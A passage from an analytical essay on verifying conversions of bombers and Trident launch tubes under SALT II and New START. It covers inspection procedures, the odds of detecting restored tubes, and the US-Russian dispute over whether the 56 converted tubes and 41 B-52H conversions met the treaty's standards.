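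The treaty set a lower standard for cruise missiles. For bombers of types that already existed, including the B-52 and the Soviet Tu-95, any "externally observable" difference was enough to distinguish those equipped for long-range cruise missiles from the rest, even if it had nothing to do with carrying the missiles. Such a difference is a label, and its value depends on the owner applying it honestly.

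The stricter rule applied specifically to 31 Myasishchev aircraft, which the United States called Bisons and the Soviet Union used as aerial refueling tankers. They were of the same type as a Soviet heavy bomber, and the treaty required the Soviet Union to give them functionally related observable differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The treaty did not specify which parts to remove or how the aircraft should look afterward.

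SALT II never entered into force, so the six months never began. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that both countries still honoured its terms until 1986, but it is unclear what that meant for a deadline counted from entry into force. The clause is therefore better evidence of what the negotiators thought a convincing conversion should involve than of whether the method worked.

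In some cases, the two sides relied on agreement instead of the visible evidence they had meant to use for the tankers. They agreed that the Soviet Tu-142, a submarine-hunting relative of the Tu-95 bomber, was in its current form a different type of aircraft, and exempted it from the rule on observable differences. They also agreed to leave out 177 old American launchers for Atlas and Titan I missiles, which were out of service and partly dismantled.

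New START required nuclear and non-nuclear bombers of the same type to be "distinguishable". The American commentary explains that this referred to "the totality of functional and external differences" visible to satellites or to inspectors during a visit. This improved on SALT II in one way, because a difference inside the aircraft could now count. But the difference no longer had to indicate that the aircraft couldn't perform the relevant mission. Instead, a separate rule required converted bombers to be incapable of using nuclear weapons.

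A visible difference does not prove that a bomber has lost its nuclear capability. In an invented example, an air force fits a small metal fin to the fuselage of each bomber it converts and cuts the internal cable that nuclear weapons need. The fin is visible in photographs but doesn't affect what the bomber can carry. The bomber loses its nuclear capability because of the cut cable, which nobody can see from outside. An inspector who sees the fin learns only that the air force puts this bomber in its conventional category, because the bomber would look the same if the cable were intact.

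SALT II could require a difference that was both visible and functional because a tanker doesn't need to drop bombs, so its owner can give up large, conspicuous parts of a bomber. A conventional bomber needs nearly everything that a nuclear one does. Liang reported that General Robert Kehler, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in May 2011 that a converted bomber should be unable to deliver nuclear weapons but keep its full conventional capability. An owner with that aim will change as little as possible, and its changes may well be small and out of sight. It then has to find or add something else for inspectors to recognise.

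### One bomber's path out of the count

In the initial exchange of data, a B-52H that the United States meant to convert, other than the first, appears as a deployed nuclear bomber at its home base, with its identifier. It remains listed there even if it spends some time at another airfield. It counts as one toward each of the three limits, 700, 1,550 and 800. The United States has little chance to cheat at this point, because a B-52 left out of the database would be hard to hide, and inspectors at air bases look for undeclared bombers as well as declared ones.

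The bomber then goes to a repair plant for conversion. It becomes non-deployed, so it no longer counts toward the limits of 700 and 1,550 but still counts toward the limit of 800. The United States must notify Russia of the change. (Under a special agreement, nuclear bombers undergoing conversion at Davis-Monthan, an air force base in Arizona, still counted as deployed at their home bases.) Russia knows where the aircraft is, and satellites may show it arriving, but Russia doesn't know whether the workers are converting it, repairing an engine or doing nothing.

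Russia knows from the description of the procedure and the exhibition of the first converted B-52H how workers are supposed to convert later ones. But the later bombers get no exhibitions of their own. Workers could do less to one of them than they did to the exhibited bomber, and neither the description nor the exhibition would reveal this. Russia raised this objection about the other 40 B-52Hs. Liang reported that in May 2011 the Pentagon was still deciding how to convert the B-52H, though it had shown Russia its first converted B-1B a few weeks earlier.

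When the work is finished, the United States sends another notification and the bomber no longer counts toward the limit of 800. Russian inspectors can come during the 30-day viewing period to read the bomber's identifier and look for the distinguishing features they saw at the exhibition, but if they don't come, Russia has only the notification.

Even during a visit, a country could cheat by substitution. For example, the United States could properly convert only one B-52H and put a new number on it before each inspection. A reflective particle tag would prevent this, unlike a plain number. The fraud gets harder as the number of claimed conversions grows. Inspectors who found ten supposedly converted bombers parked together would expect ten different numbers and ten sets of distinguishing features, which one aircraft could not provide.

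Partial conversion is easier to hide. The United States could leave some of an aircraft's nuclear equipment working, and the aircraft would still match the database, carry the right identifier and show the right external differences. Inspectors would have to examine the equipment itself, and know which parts mattered, to find the fraud.

At the next six-monthly update, the bomber moves to the row for heavy bombers with non-nuclear armaments, so the nuclear bomber total falls by one and the non-nuclear total rises by one. Russia can check that these changes agree with the earlier notifications. This would expose a careless false claim but not a careful one, because the same government supplied both the totals and the notifications.

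The bomber may then return to a base it shares with nuclear B-52Hs. New START generally banned such mixed bases, but the two sides had agreed to an exception for bombers of the same type, and the United States had told Russia during the negotiations that it planned to use it. Identifiers and visible differences are more useful at a shared base, because inspectors must tell the converted aircraft from others that look much like them. Sharing a base also puts the converted bomber near crews and equipment that support the nuclear mission. If technicians secretly restored its nuclear equipment, they could leave its external features in place, and its number would stay the same. The database would still list it as non-nuclear until the United States reported the change.

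## What exhibitions and inspections can establish

Verifying that a bomber or launch tube had been converted required inspecting it in person. New START let inspectors do this shortly after the work, to confirm that the owner had done it, and on later visits, to check that nobody had undone it. Each time, they compared the item with the first converted item of its type, which the owner had shown them at a one-time exhibition.

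### From the first notice to the exhibition

Each January, the two sides told each other how many items of each type they planned to convert or eliminate that year. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the owner then sent three notices for each item, though one message could cover several items. The first notice had to arrive at least 30 days before work began, the second within five days after it began, and the third within five days after it ended. The first notice gave the other side a month to plan satellite passes over the right base or plant.

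At the exhibition, the owner demonstrated the result of the conversion and identified the distinguishing features, which were the declared differences between converted and unconverted items. The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* required the host to photograph the features of both the nuclear and the non-nuclear version, from angles that would let inspectors find each one again. The prints had to be at least 18 by 24 centimetres, with the object filling at least 80 per cent of the picture's height or width. The exhibition's report recorded the features of a converted submarine tube, and inspectors used that record on later visits.

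The two sides also held exhibitions of new weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that in November 2019 Russia showed American inspectors the Avangard, a hypersonic glide vehicle launched on a ballistic missile.

The annex let inspectors on later visits confirm, "using the recorded distinguishing features", that a converted tube could not launch a missile. This assumes that no tube with those features can launch one. If the exhibited conversion leaves some way to fire a missile, every tube that matches it has the same weakness, and inspectors who check them all will still record a match each time.

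For later items of the same type, the other side relied on the 30-day viewing period. A bomber could not fly during this period, so inspectors knew where to find it and the owner could not finish the conversion elsewhere. The owner lost the use of the aircraft for up to a month.

### Confirming once and checking again

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017). Up to ten could be Type One inspections, at the bases for deployed missiles, missile submarines and bombers. Up to eight could be Type Two inspections, which mostly covered places that handled non-deployed items, such as storage sites, missile repair plants and test ranges.

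START I had allowed 28 inspections a year, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* lists nine types. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that New START's 18 inspections were equivalent to the old 28, because a Type One inspection could verify data that had previously taken two visits. Counting the ten Type One inspections twice and the other eight once gives 28, which is a fair measure of how much data inspectors could check. But an owner considering cheating at a particular base would care more about how often inspectors might come, and New START allowed ten fewer visits a year.

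Type Two inspections gave one-time confirmation of a conversion. At a submarine base, inspectors could use them only to check the results of converting tubes on missile submarines. At a conversion plant for bombers, they could confirm that a nuclear bomber had become a non-nuclear one. These visits used up the allowance quickly. If the US Navy finished one submarine at a time, Russia would have needed 14 inspections to see every boat just after its conversion, nearly two years' allowance. Inspecting 40 bombers separately would have taken five years' allowance, although a team could presumably see several aircraft at once if the air force finished them close together.

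Part Five of the Protocol, which governs inspections, gives inspectors the right to return later. The American commentary explains that Type One inspections at submarine bases could confirm that converted tubes "have not undergone reconversion and remain incapable of launching SLBMs". Russia could therefore return to a submarine years after the work to check that the conversion had not been undone, though each visit used one of its ten Type One inspections.

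The right to recheck bombers was narrower, or at least less explicit. The commentary mentions repeat checks at "certain airbases" under an agreed statement on the B-1B, a side agreement attached to the Protocol. The agreed statement's special measures applied once the United States had converted every B-1B. If converted bombers moved to a base no longer on the treaty's list of declared facilities, inspectors could use a Type Two visit to check them there. The commentary also mentions that inspectors generally use distinguishing features to look for reconversion. But its list of inspection purposes does not name converted B-52Hs, even though these shared bases with nuclear B-52Hs.

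### What happened on a visit

The inspecting country had to give at least 32 hours' notice before its team landed, but it did not have to reveal where the team was going. Within four hours of landing, the team leader named the type of inspection and the site, and the host then had one hour to freeze activity there.

During the freeze at a submarine base, the host could not move missile submarines into dry dock or out of the declared waters, which extended five kilometres from the base's shoreline. Crews could not open a converted tube's hatch if it was closed when the freeze began. At an air base, no bomber could leave, and crews could not start loading or unloading weapons. These rules stayed in force for a chosen tube or bomber until the inspectors reached it. The host therefore had little time to hide anything once it knew the destination, though it had more than a day to prepare if it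 was willing to act on a guess.

After arriving at a converted tube, inspectors could watch it continuously while the crew prepared it. They could examine everything the crew took out, to make sure that none of it was a missile's first stage or equipment that had made the tube usable. The escort then chose a place with a clear view, from which up to five inspectors could look inside and check each feature against the exhibition record. If an object remained in the tube, the escort had to satisfy them that it was not a missile's first stage, removing it if necessary.

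The rules were different for the four submarines that the United States had refitted to carry cruise missiles. On these boats, inspectors checked that the launchers still lacked the critical components that the exhibition had shown to be missing. They could also examine anything the crew was about to install in a tube during preparation, to make sure it wasn't meant to disable a working launcher just before the inspection. The annex's procedure for converted tubes on missile submarines gave inspectors the right to examine items removed from a tube, but didn't mention items about to be installed.

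Bomber inspections were shorter. Each inspector could view a chosen nuclear bomber for up to 15 minutes, again from a place the escort chose. The inspector could confirm the bomber's type, read its unique identifier, check for any declared distinguishing features, and look into the weapons bay to count the nuclear weapons on board. The host could put soft covers over the weapons as long as inspectors could still count them. Hosts could also cover warheads on missiles under a similar condition. In 2005, under START I, the United States accused Russia of failing to meet that condition. Covers protect a weapon's design, but they leave inspectors able only to count the covered shapes.

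If the escort said that an object on a bomber was not nuclear, the host could choose to prove it with a neutron detector, since nuclear warheads give off neutrons. Under the *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the escort first measured the background radiation twice, at least 50 metres from the aircraft, and averaged the results. Random counts of this kind usually vary by about the square root of their average, so the annex set the threshold at the average background plus four times its square root. With a background of 100 counts, for example, the threshold was 100 + 4 × 10 = 140. The escort then took two readings between seven centimetres and two metres from the object. If their average did not exceed the threshold, the object counted as non-nuclear under the treaty.

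Nothing comparable existed for conversions. The detector could show that an object in a weapons bay was not a nuclear weapon, but not whether the aircraft was able to carry one.

### Measurements, photographs and records

The inspectors' own equipment was simple: tape measures, compasses, flashlights, radiation dosimeters and seals that would show tampering. They measured each dimension at least twice, and if the average was within three per cent of the figure in the shared data, they had to accept that figure. These measurements were precise enough to tell one missile type from another, but would have helped less with a converted bomber, where the important change might be a missing connector.

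When a question or ambiguity arose about an object or building, an escort photographed it with a camera the host supplied. Inspectors could not bring a camera to the site or take pictures themselves. Before each photograph, the two sides agreed on the angle and the escort placed a measuring stick against the object. Once the inspectors confirmed that a print was sharp enough, the escort printed two more for the inspection report. Each had a description in English and Russian and the signatures of the team leader and an escort.

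This procedure gave both governments the same photographs to consult in a dispute, so neither could later claim that the other had misdescribed what was there. But it applied only to doubtful cases. When an inspection raised no questions, the team produced a written record of what it had confirmed, with no new photographs for comparison at the next visit.

Inspectors also had no power to rule on what they found. A neutron reading above the threshold went into the inspection report. A broken seal on a satellite receiver (the device used to confirm a silo's location) was also recorded there, and the inspection continued. A team that thought a converted tube could still fire a missile could describe the problem and ask for photographs, but only the two governments could decide what to do about it.

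### Where inspectors could not go

Shipyards were off limits to inspectors, probably because they also build and repair attack submarines and other ships that the treaty did not limit, and navies closely guard the details of those ships' hulls and reactors. But a shipyard is also the most natural place to restore a launch tube. Satellites could show a submarine entering a yard and leaving months later, but not what workers had done inside the hull. Inspectors might get a chance to look into its tubes after it returned to base, so excluding shipyards delayed a check without ruling it out.

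Bomber repair plants were a similar gap. The treaty allowed Type Two inspections at plants that repaired missiles and mobile launchers and at plants that converted bombers, but the commentary's list does not include plants that only repaired bombers. If an owner secretly reversed a conversion at one of those plants, the other side would have to discover it at the aircraft's base.

Inspectors at missile and submarine bases were also limited to looking inside containers, vehicles and buildings large enough to hold a treaty-limited item. This rule is sensible for finding hidden missiles but poor for finding the parts needed to reverse a conversion, which may fit in a crate. A navy could therefore keep a complete set of removed tube components in a storeroom near the pier without having to show them to inspectors.

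### How many inspections took place

The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections between them, by the State Department's count. Each was allowed 18 a year, which comes to 324 for both over nine full years, so both must have used nearly all of their allowance before inspections were paused in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. When the United States tried to resume inspections in 2022, Russia announced on 8 August that it was temporarily exempting all its facilities. Russia argued that Western sanctions, visa rules and flight restrictions kept its inspectors from working in the United States, but Washington denied this.

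New START allowed temporary exemptions from inspection. But according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the negotiators had in mind a base that was supporting a military operation unrelated to US-Russian rivalry, or one damaged by a natural disaster. They also agreed that exemptions should be infrequent. This is the American account, but it is hard to see how a clause written for individual facilities in exceptional circumstances could cover a whole country's nuclear forces. Inspections had not resumed when Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, and they did not resume afterward.

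The United States reached the limit of 800 in the data published in October 2017, so Russia had roughly two and a half years to check that the disputed conversions had not been reversed. It then had no inspections for almost six years, until the treaty expired.

### The chance of finding a restored tube

Even while inspections continued, Russia could visit only a sample of the submarines. Suppose that the United States had secretly restored tubes on *k* of its 14 boats, and that Russia inspected *n* different boats chosen at random. There are C(14, *n*) ways to choose *n* boats from 14, and C(14 − *k*, *n*) of these include only boats with no restored tubes. The probability of finding at least one restored boat is therefore

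1 − C(14 − *k*, *n*) / C(14, *n*).

If two boats have restored tubes and Russia inspects three boats, 220 of the 364 possible choices miss both. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 220/364, or about 40 per cent. The table gives the chance for other cases.

| Boats with restored tubes | 1 inspection | 2 inspections | 3 inspections | 5 inspections | 10 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 14% | 21% | 36% | 71% |
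| 2 | 14% | 27% | 40% | 60% | 93% |
| 4 | 29% | 51% | 67% | 87% | 99.9% |
| 7 | 50% | 77% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| 14 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Russia could not realistically have made as many submarine visits as the last column shows, because its ten Type One inspections also had to cover silos and bombers. Two or three submarine visits a year is more plausible. At that rate, inspections would probably expose a plan to restore half the fleet within a year, but they would more likely than not miss a plan involving two boats.

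Restoring the converted tubes on two boats would break the limit of 800 but hardly change the military balance. The boats have eight such tubes between them, which could carry 64 warheads at eight per missile. A government might well decide that such a small gain wasn't worth a 40 per cent risk of exposure. The risk also grows if the tubes stay restored. With three fresh random inspections each year, it rises to about 63 per cent after two years and 78 per cent after three. A government could avoid most of this risk by restoring its tubes only shortly before it meant to use them.

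The calculation assumes that inspectors can choose any of the 14 boats, but some are always at sea. This would not change the odds if the patrol schedule were unrelated to the cheating, because a random boat in port would be as likely to have restored tubes as one on patrol. But the owner sets the schedule, and if it kept two restored boats at sea whenever inspectors came, the chance of finding them would be zero, however many visits Russia made. With fewer boats to choose from, inspectors may also see the same boat twice. If Russia's three inspections were independent draws that could repeat a boat, the chance of finding at least one of two restored boats would fall from 40 to 37 per cent.

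Advance notice makes the inspection schedule easier to exploit. In the 32 hours before a team landed, a navy could send a submarine with restored tubes to sea, even without knowing which base the inspectors would choose. It would have to do this before every inspection, and satellite images might show the same boats repeatedly leaving port just before inspectors arrived. A crew might also have time to disable a restored tube again, if the work was quick enough.

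The formula also assumes that a visit to a restored boat always reveals the restoration. Suppose the navy had restored one of the four converted tubes on each of two boats, and inspectors could open only one converted tube per visit. Three visits would then have about a 10 per cent chance of finding a restored tube, because even on a boat with one, inspectors would open the wrong tube three times out of four.

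A cover inside the tube could further reduce the chance of detecting restored equipment. Under the annex, inspectors were to have a clear view of the interior, but the United States closed off the tubes when it converted them, and an inspector who can see only the closure can check only whether it is in place. If equipment beneath it could be restored without leaving a visible trace, inspecting all 14 boats would be no more likely to reveal the restoration than inspecting one.

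## The disputed Trident launch tubes: must "incapable" mean irreversible?

The US Navy took 56 Trident tubes out of the count, four on each of 14 Ohio-class submarines. Workers removed components to disable each launcher and fixed a steel closure to the top of the tube, according to *A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (Vaddi and Acton, 2020), a proposal from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Russia objects that its inspectors could not see that the components had been removed, and that the closure could easily come off.

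Pressure from a gas generator, a small solid-fuel charge, pushes a Trident missile out of the submarine and through the water. The first-stage motor ignites only after the missile has left the submarine. The navy apparently removed the gas generators, so a missile loaded into the tube would have nothing to eject it. But the tube's length and width did not change, so a Trident, about 13 metres long and two metres across, would still fit if someone removed the closure.

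In its December 2018 letter, Russia said its inspectors had examined the changes on one boat, the USS West Virginia, according to The War Zone's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt* (2019). Russia also claimed in the letter that it had been unable to confirm the tube conversions since 2015, according to *Russia Claims US Violating Treaty Over 'Unverified' B-52 Bombers, Missiles* (2019), so its doubts began at least two years before the treaty's limits took effect.

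### What the Protocol allowed

New START's Protocol covered the conversion of individual tubes as well as of every tube on a boat, so the navy was entitled to disable four and keep the other 20. It could do the work using any of three procedures:

- reduce the tube's height or diameter so that it "can no longer contain the smallest SLBM deployed" by the owner;
- remove components that the tube needs to launch a missile;
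- use another procedure, which the owner has developed and notified to the other party.

The American commentary, the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, explains that whichever procedure the owner chose, the tube had to end up incapable of launching an SLBM and the other party had to be able to confirm the result.

The access and knowledge an inspector needs differ greatly between the procedures. If the owner has shortened or narrowed the tube, an inspector needs a view inside and a tape measure. If the owner has removed components, the inspector has to know where they used to be, see that place and understand why a launch is impossible without them. Which components are essential also depends on the missile. Russia's RSM-54, a liquid-fuelled submarine missile, uses no gas generator, so to convert one of its tubes Russia would have to remove something else and persuade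 American inspectors that it was essential.

Removing the gas generators fits the Protocol's option on components. The steel closure fits neither that option nor the one on height and diameter, so the United States may have notified the combination as a procedure of its own. The notification that would settle this is not public.

### The American argument

The American case for leaving the tubes out of the count has four premises:

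1. The treaty requires a converted tube to be incapable of launching a missile. It does not require the conversion to be irreversible.
2. The owner may use any of the permitted procedures, and removing launch components is one of them.
3. The navy removed those components from all 56 tubes, so none of them can launch a missile.
4. If the navy put the components back, Russian inspectors could discover it while the treaty was in force.

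The War Zone reports that the United States made the points about irreversibility and inspection in answer to Russia's accusations.

The claim that "incapable" need not mean irreversible is well founded. Negotiators had already specified something close to permanence in START II, which required that the steel ring in a converted SS-18 silo be impossible to remove without destroying it. New START has no such requirement for launch tubes. One of its listed procedures is to remove a component, which a crew can usually put back, so that procedure would hardly ever satisfy the treaty if "incapable" meant irreversibly incapable. The Congressional Research Service describes New START's conversion and elimination rules as "far less demanding" than those of START I, which also suggests that the negotiators were not aiming at permanence.

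But an awkward consequence of the American reading is that the ceiling of 800 depends partly on how an owner classifies a tube, regardless of how long it would take to make the tube work again. Suppose that two tubes on the same submarine both lack a gas generator. Technicians have removed one generator for servicing, and the navy has declared the other tube converted. Neither tube can launch a missile today, but the one under maintenance still counts toward the limit as a non-deployed launcher, while the converted one doesn't. If "incapable" means only that a tube cannot launch a missile at present, the word does not distinguish between them. The United States can give the coherent legal answer that the difference is procedural, because it gave notice of the conversion, held an exhibition and made the submarine available for inspection.

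Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst of Russian nuclear forces, began with this problem when he examined the dispute in April 2018. He thought Russia probably had a point, because a tube that could take a missile again after some work seemed to him to count as a non-deployed launcher. He suggested that the United States should pour concrete into the tubes or do something similar if it wanted to exclude them. He had relied on the Protocol's general provisions, and he added a correction on 18 April after someone directed him to the list of procedures for submarine tubes. Any one of those procedures was enough, so the navy could remove a gas generator instead of pouring concrete. Russia's case was perhaps weaker than he had thought, though he still believed it had some merit.

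He was right on both counts. The list shows that the navy did not have to alter the tube's dimensions and could lawfully remove components instead. But it had to do so in a way that inspectors could check, because the requirement that Russia be able to confirm the result applied to listed and unlisted procedures alike.

No public evidence suggests that the navy left the components in place, and Vaddi and Acton conclude that the United States chose the method in good faith. But outsiders have only the American government's word for what is under the closures.

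The premise about inspection is weaker than it first appears. Russia had the right to reinspect converted tubes, but each inspection covered only one, as Vaddi and Acton note, and the closure hid whatever was underneath. Checking the closure was still useful, because a navy would have to remove it to prepare the tube for use, and inspectors might arrive while it was off.

The premise also holds only "while the treaty was in force", and inspections stopped long before the treaty expired. *Letter to Trump on New START Expiration* (Senator Merkley's office, 2026) points out that the expiry left the two countries without a formal framework governing their strategic forces for the first time since the 1970s. The expiry also removed the legal bar to restoring the tubes. This doesn't show that the United States broke the treaty earlier. But Russia also had to plan for the years after the treaty,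 so the condition of the tubes when inspections ended for good mattered a good deal.

### The Russian argument

Russia's argument also has four premises, the last of which goes well beyond the others:

1. The owner must convert a tube in such a way that the other party can confirm the result.
2. The closure hides the inside of the tube, and the United States would not let inspectors verify that the components were missing.
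3. The closure can be removed, so the navy could return the tube to use.
4. Until Russia accepts the conversion, the tube stays in the count.

The first premise is simply what the Protocol requires, and the American commentary states it in almost the same words.

The second appears to be true. Vaddi and Acton report that the United States was unwilling to let inspectors verify that the components were gone. It presumably wanted to protect details of a launch system it still uses in the other 20 tubes on each boat. The refusal is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the exhibition, which the American commentary describes as "to demonstrate the conversion procedures used". If the navy had disabled the tubes by removing components, the exhibition left out the main part of the procedure, because Russia could not see that the components were missing.

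On the United States' own reading of the treaty, inspectors could not confirm a conversion just by seeing the steel closure at the top of the tube. No missile can leave while the closure is in place, but the same is true of a padlocked hatch, and nobody thinks that a padlock converts a launcher. The closure is better than a padlock because it is harder to remove, but the United States says the treaty did not regulate the difficulty of reversal. To show that the tubes had lost a capability in a more substantial sense, it had to rely on the removal of components, which inspectors couldn't check.

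The United States offered to let Russian officials inspect the steel closure more closely, according to The War Zone. Russia called the American offers "a step in the right direction" but asked for additional measures. A closer inspection might have shown how firmly workers had attached the closure, but not what was below it.

Russia is probably right that the closure can be removed, but this does not establish a violation, because the treaty did not require irreversibility. Russia also complained that the closure kept inspectors from verifying that the tube could not *contain* an SLBM. That was more than the Protocol required. The tube had to be too small for a missile only if the owner chose to reduce its height or diameter. An owner that removed components instead could leave a tube in which a missile would fit, provided that the missile could not be launched.

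The two objections are more persuasive together than separately, because the American method left the tube at full size and inspectors could not see the change that was supposed to disable it. If they could have seen the empty space where the gas generator used to be, it would have mattered less that the navy could put one back, because a later inspection could reveal it. Seeing the launch equipment would also have mattered less if the navy had made the tube too short for a Trident.

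### Does a right to confirm amount to a veto?

The Protocol's requirement that the other party "can confirm" the results has two possible meanings. It may mean that the other government must be satisfied, in which case Russia could keep any tube in the American count by refusing to accept its conversion. Or it may mean that the owner must make it possible for a competent inspector to confirm the result using the treaty's procedures, whatever the inspector's government then said.

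Russia has argued for something close to the first. Vaddi and Acton, citing the letter of December 2018, say its position is that converted items leave the count only after Russia accepts the procedures. In a statement reported by TASS in October 2018, the Russian foreign ministry attributed the American reductions to "unilateral conversion", which suggests that an owner cannot convert a tube on its own.

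Several features of the treaty suggest that the other party could not veto a conversion. It had the right to confirm a conversion by inspection, but it did not have to use that right. If a tube could leave the count only after the other party confirmed its conversion, that party could have blocked every conversion by not sending inspectors. START had avoided this problem for bombers, whose category changed at the end of the viewing period even if no inspectors came. New START's 30-day period for submarines with newly converted tubes is naturally read the same way, as a time in which the other party could inspect or let its right lapse.

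The rule on new procedures supports the same conclusion. An owner could keep using a new procedure that the other party questioned. The negotiators are unlikely to have denied each side a veto over untested methods but given it one over the results of methods listed in the treaty.

The *Article-by-Article Analysis* provides some evidence for the other side. It says that an owner could put a converted item to other uses after completing the procedures "and confirmation of the completion of conversion". For eliminated submarine tubes, it describes completion of the work and a notification as sufficient to end their treaty status, but it has no matching sentence for converted tubes. The *Analysis* therefore seems to treat confirmation as a real step in a conversion. But it also explains that items leave the treaty's limits through conversion or elimination and notification, in accordance with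 the Protocol, and it mentions no need for the other party's acceptance. Russia could fairly respond that a conversion accords with the Protocol only if its results can be confirmed, but that supports the second meaning of "can confirm", under which the owner has to make confirmation possible.

The better reading is that the conversions did not need Russia's approval, but they may still have failed to meet the standard set by the second meaning. A competent inspector who saw what the Russians were allowed to see could have established that a closure was in place, but not that the launch components were gone. Russia therefore had a good complaint about what it was allowed to see.

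Vaddi and Acton think that if the positions were reversed, Washington "would probably be raising the same objections". This is hard to dispute. If Russia had fixed steel plates over four tubes on each of its submarines and refused to show what had been removed underneath, American senators would not have accepted the argument that the treaty's text omits the word "irreversible".

In December 2023, ten months after Russia suspended the treaty, the Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* still listed the American conversions among the issues that Russia could pursue if both sides returned to full implementation. (The commission is a group of American, Russian and German arms control specialists.) The paper also said that each side could probably monitor the number of the other's launchers with fairly high confidence using satellites and other national technical means. That judgment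 is easier to accept for silos and whole submarines than for individual tubes, since a satellite can't see whether a tube contains a gas generator.

### The four submarines that Russia accepted

The navy had already refitted four Ohio-class boats to carry Tomahawk cruise missiles, reducing both the length and the diameter of their Trident tubes. Vaddi and Acton report that Russia acknowledged this made the tubes verifiably incapable of launching SLBMs, and they think the United States could probably have avoided the later controversy by converting the 56 tubes the same way.

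These boats still have their hulls and missile compartments, so a determined shipyard could presumably remove whatever made the tubes shorter and narrower and reinstall launch equipment. Russia accepted the boats anyway, which means it did not insist on strict irreversibility. It accepted a physical change that inspectors could see and that would be laborious to undo. Its complaint about the 56 tubes is therefore more convincing as a demand for the same treatment than as a demand for permanence.

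The comparison has limits, because the navy needed the tubes on the cruise-missile boats for a new weapon and so had its own reason to alter them. The four disabled tubes on each missile submarine had no new use, so the only reason to spend money reshaping them would have been to satisfy a treaty partner. The navy also had a cheaper method that the Protocol appeared to permit.

The 56 tubes are also more worrying for Russia because of the boats they are on. A cruise-missile submarine has no working Trident tubes, so to return one to nuclear use, the navy would have to rebuild the tube and give the boat a Trident crew, missiles and fire-control equipment. A ballistic-missile submarine with four disabled tubes already has the crew, missiles and equipment because it uses them for its other 20 tubes. A method that was adequate for a whole boat might therefore be slightly less reassuring for a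 few tubes on a boat that still carries Tridents, although a tube that is physically too small for the missile is a serious obstacle in either case.

### A physical standard for launch tubes

Vaddi and Acton proposed making the cruise-missile submarines the model for a treaty to follow New START. They wanted future conversions to use procedures that both sides had already accepted where possible, and to come with more openness about the results. For submarine tubes, their proposal had four parts:

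- the owner would have to reduce the length or diameter of the tube until an SLBM could not physically fit;
- inspectors would be able to look into the tube from the top of the submarine to confirm the reduction;
- the United States would have to convert the existing 56 tubes again to this standard if it wanted to keep them out of the count;
- inspectors visiting a submarine to check one of its missiles would be able to inspect every converted tube on the boat.

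Under the first two parts, inspectors would only need to compare the space in the tube with the dimensions of a missile, which both sides already declared under New START. They would not need to know how a Trident leaves its tube or which components are essential, and the same test would work for Russian missiles that have no gas generator. The owner might also have less to hide. A steel liner, for example, could cover sensitive fittings on the tube wall while letting an inspector see that the space inside was too narrow.

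With one tube per inspection, Russia would have needed 56 visits to see every converted tube. The right to see all four on a boat would cut that to 14. At three submarine visits a year, this would take less than five years instead of almost 19, provided no visit repeated an earlier one. The change would also help against a navy that restored only one of the four tubes on a boat. If it did this on two of its 14 boats, three random visits in a year would have about a 40 per cent chance of finding a restored tube, compared with 10 per cent under the one-tube rule.

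Most of the burden would fall on the United States, which would have to pay for 56 conversions twice and schedule the work on 14 busy submarines. It could do the work during scheduled overhauls, but that might take years. If it refused, the tubes would be counted as launchers again. Vaddi and Acton propose no new numerical limits, but under a ceiling of 800 the United States would have been at 856 and would have had to give up 56 other launchers, such as empty Minuteman silos. Added steel or concrete would also affect a submarine's weight and balance. This is probably manageable, because the owner need not fill the whole tube and the tube no longer carries the weight of a missile, but naval engineers would have to work out the effect for each class of submarine.

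American officials might object that converting the tubes again would amount to admitting that Russia had been right. The proposal partly addresses this by making the new standard a term of a new treaty and accepting that the United States acted in good faith under the old one. Some officials might also want to keep tubes that the navy could restore fairly quickly, as insurance against a Russian build-up. That preference is understandable but awkward for the American position on New START, since valuing the disabled tubes because they can be restored implies that Russia was reasonable to worry about them.

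Russia might object that even a shortened or narrowed tube can be rebuilt. Vaddi and Acton answer that Moscow accepted this method for the cruise-missile submarines and should accept it again. That precedent is a good argument, but it would not bind a Russian government that preferred to keep the grievance to use in bargaining. Both countries would also lose some of the freedom New START gave them to choose cheaper procedures, and Russia reportedly complained about the cost of conversion and elimination under START I.

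The proposal also leaves a gap by requiring the tube to be too small for a missile without specifying how firmly the owner must attach whatever narrows it. A thin sleeve that a crew could lift out with a crane in an afternoon would reduce the diameter just as well as one welded to the tube wall, and an inspector looking down from the deck might not be able to tell the two apart. A rule like START II's for the silo ring would be a sensible addition.

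## Converted bombers: when nuclear and conventional equipment overlap

A navy can make a launch tube too narrow for its missile, and an inspector can measure the tube to check. An air force can't make a comparable change to a bomber that it wants to keep in conventional service, because nuclear and conventional missions share equipment. The AGM-86 cruise missile, for example, can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and the B-52H carries both versions on pylons under its wings. Altering the pylons so that the nuclear version didn't fit would also rule out the conventional one. Both missions also use the same airframe and engines, and a crew trained on a nuclear B-52H can fly a converted one.

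To enable and arm a nuclear weapon, the crew has to send it signals through switches, connectors and wires that conventional weapons don't need. The United States says it changed these parts, which make up a tiny fraction of the aircraft, on 41 B-52Hs.

### What workers changed on the B-52H

New START's Protocol listed two procedures for converting a bomber and let the owner develop another. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, one of the listed procedures dealt with the aircraft's "external attachments", where the pylons fit. START I had used the narrower term "external attachment joints". The negotiators broadened the term so that the owner could alter other parts of an attachment without altering the joint. Every procedure had to leave the bomber incapable of "employing" nuclear weapons.

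START I had required weapons bays and attachment points that could not *carry* nuclear weapons. A bomber that can hold a nuclear missile under its wing but cannot arm it could fail that test and still pass New START's, so the American method of converting the B-52H makes sense only under New START.

Most of what outsiders know about the method comes from Russia's unsigned letter of December 2018, of which The Wall Street Journal obtained a translation. As quoted by TWZ, the current name of The War Zone, the United States had told Russia that it would:

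- remove the nuclear code enabling switch and an interconnection box;
- mount an inhibitor plate for the switch;
- remove the relevant cable connectors;
- cap the relevant bundles of wire.

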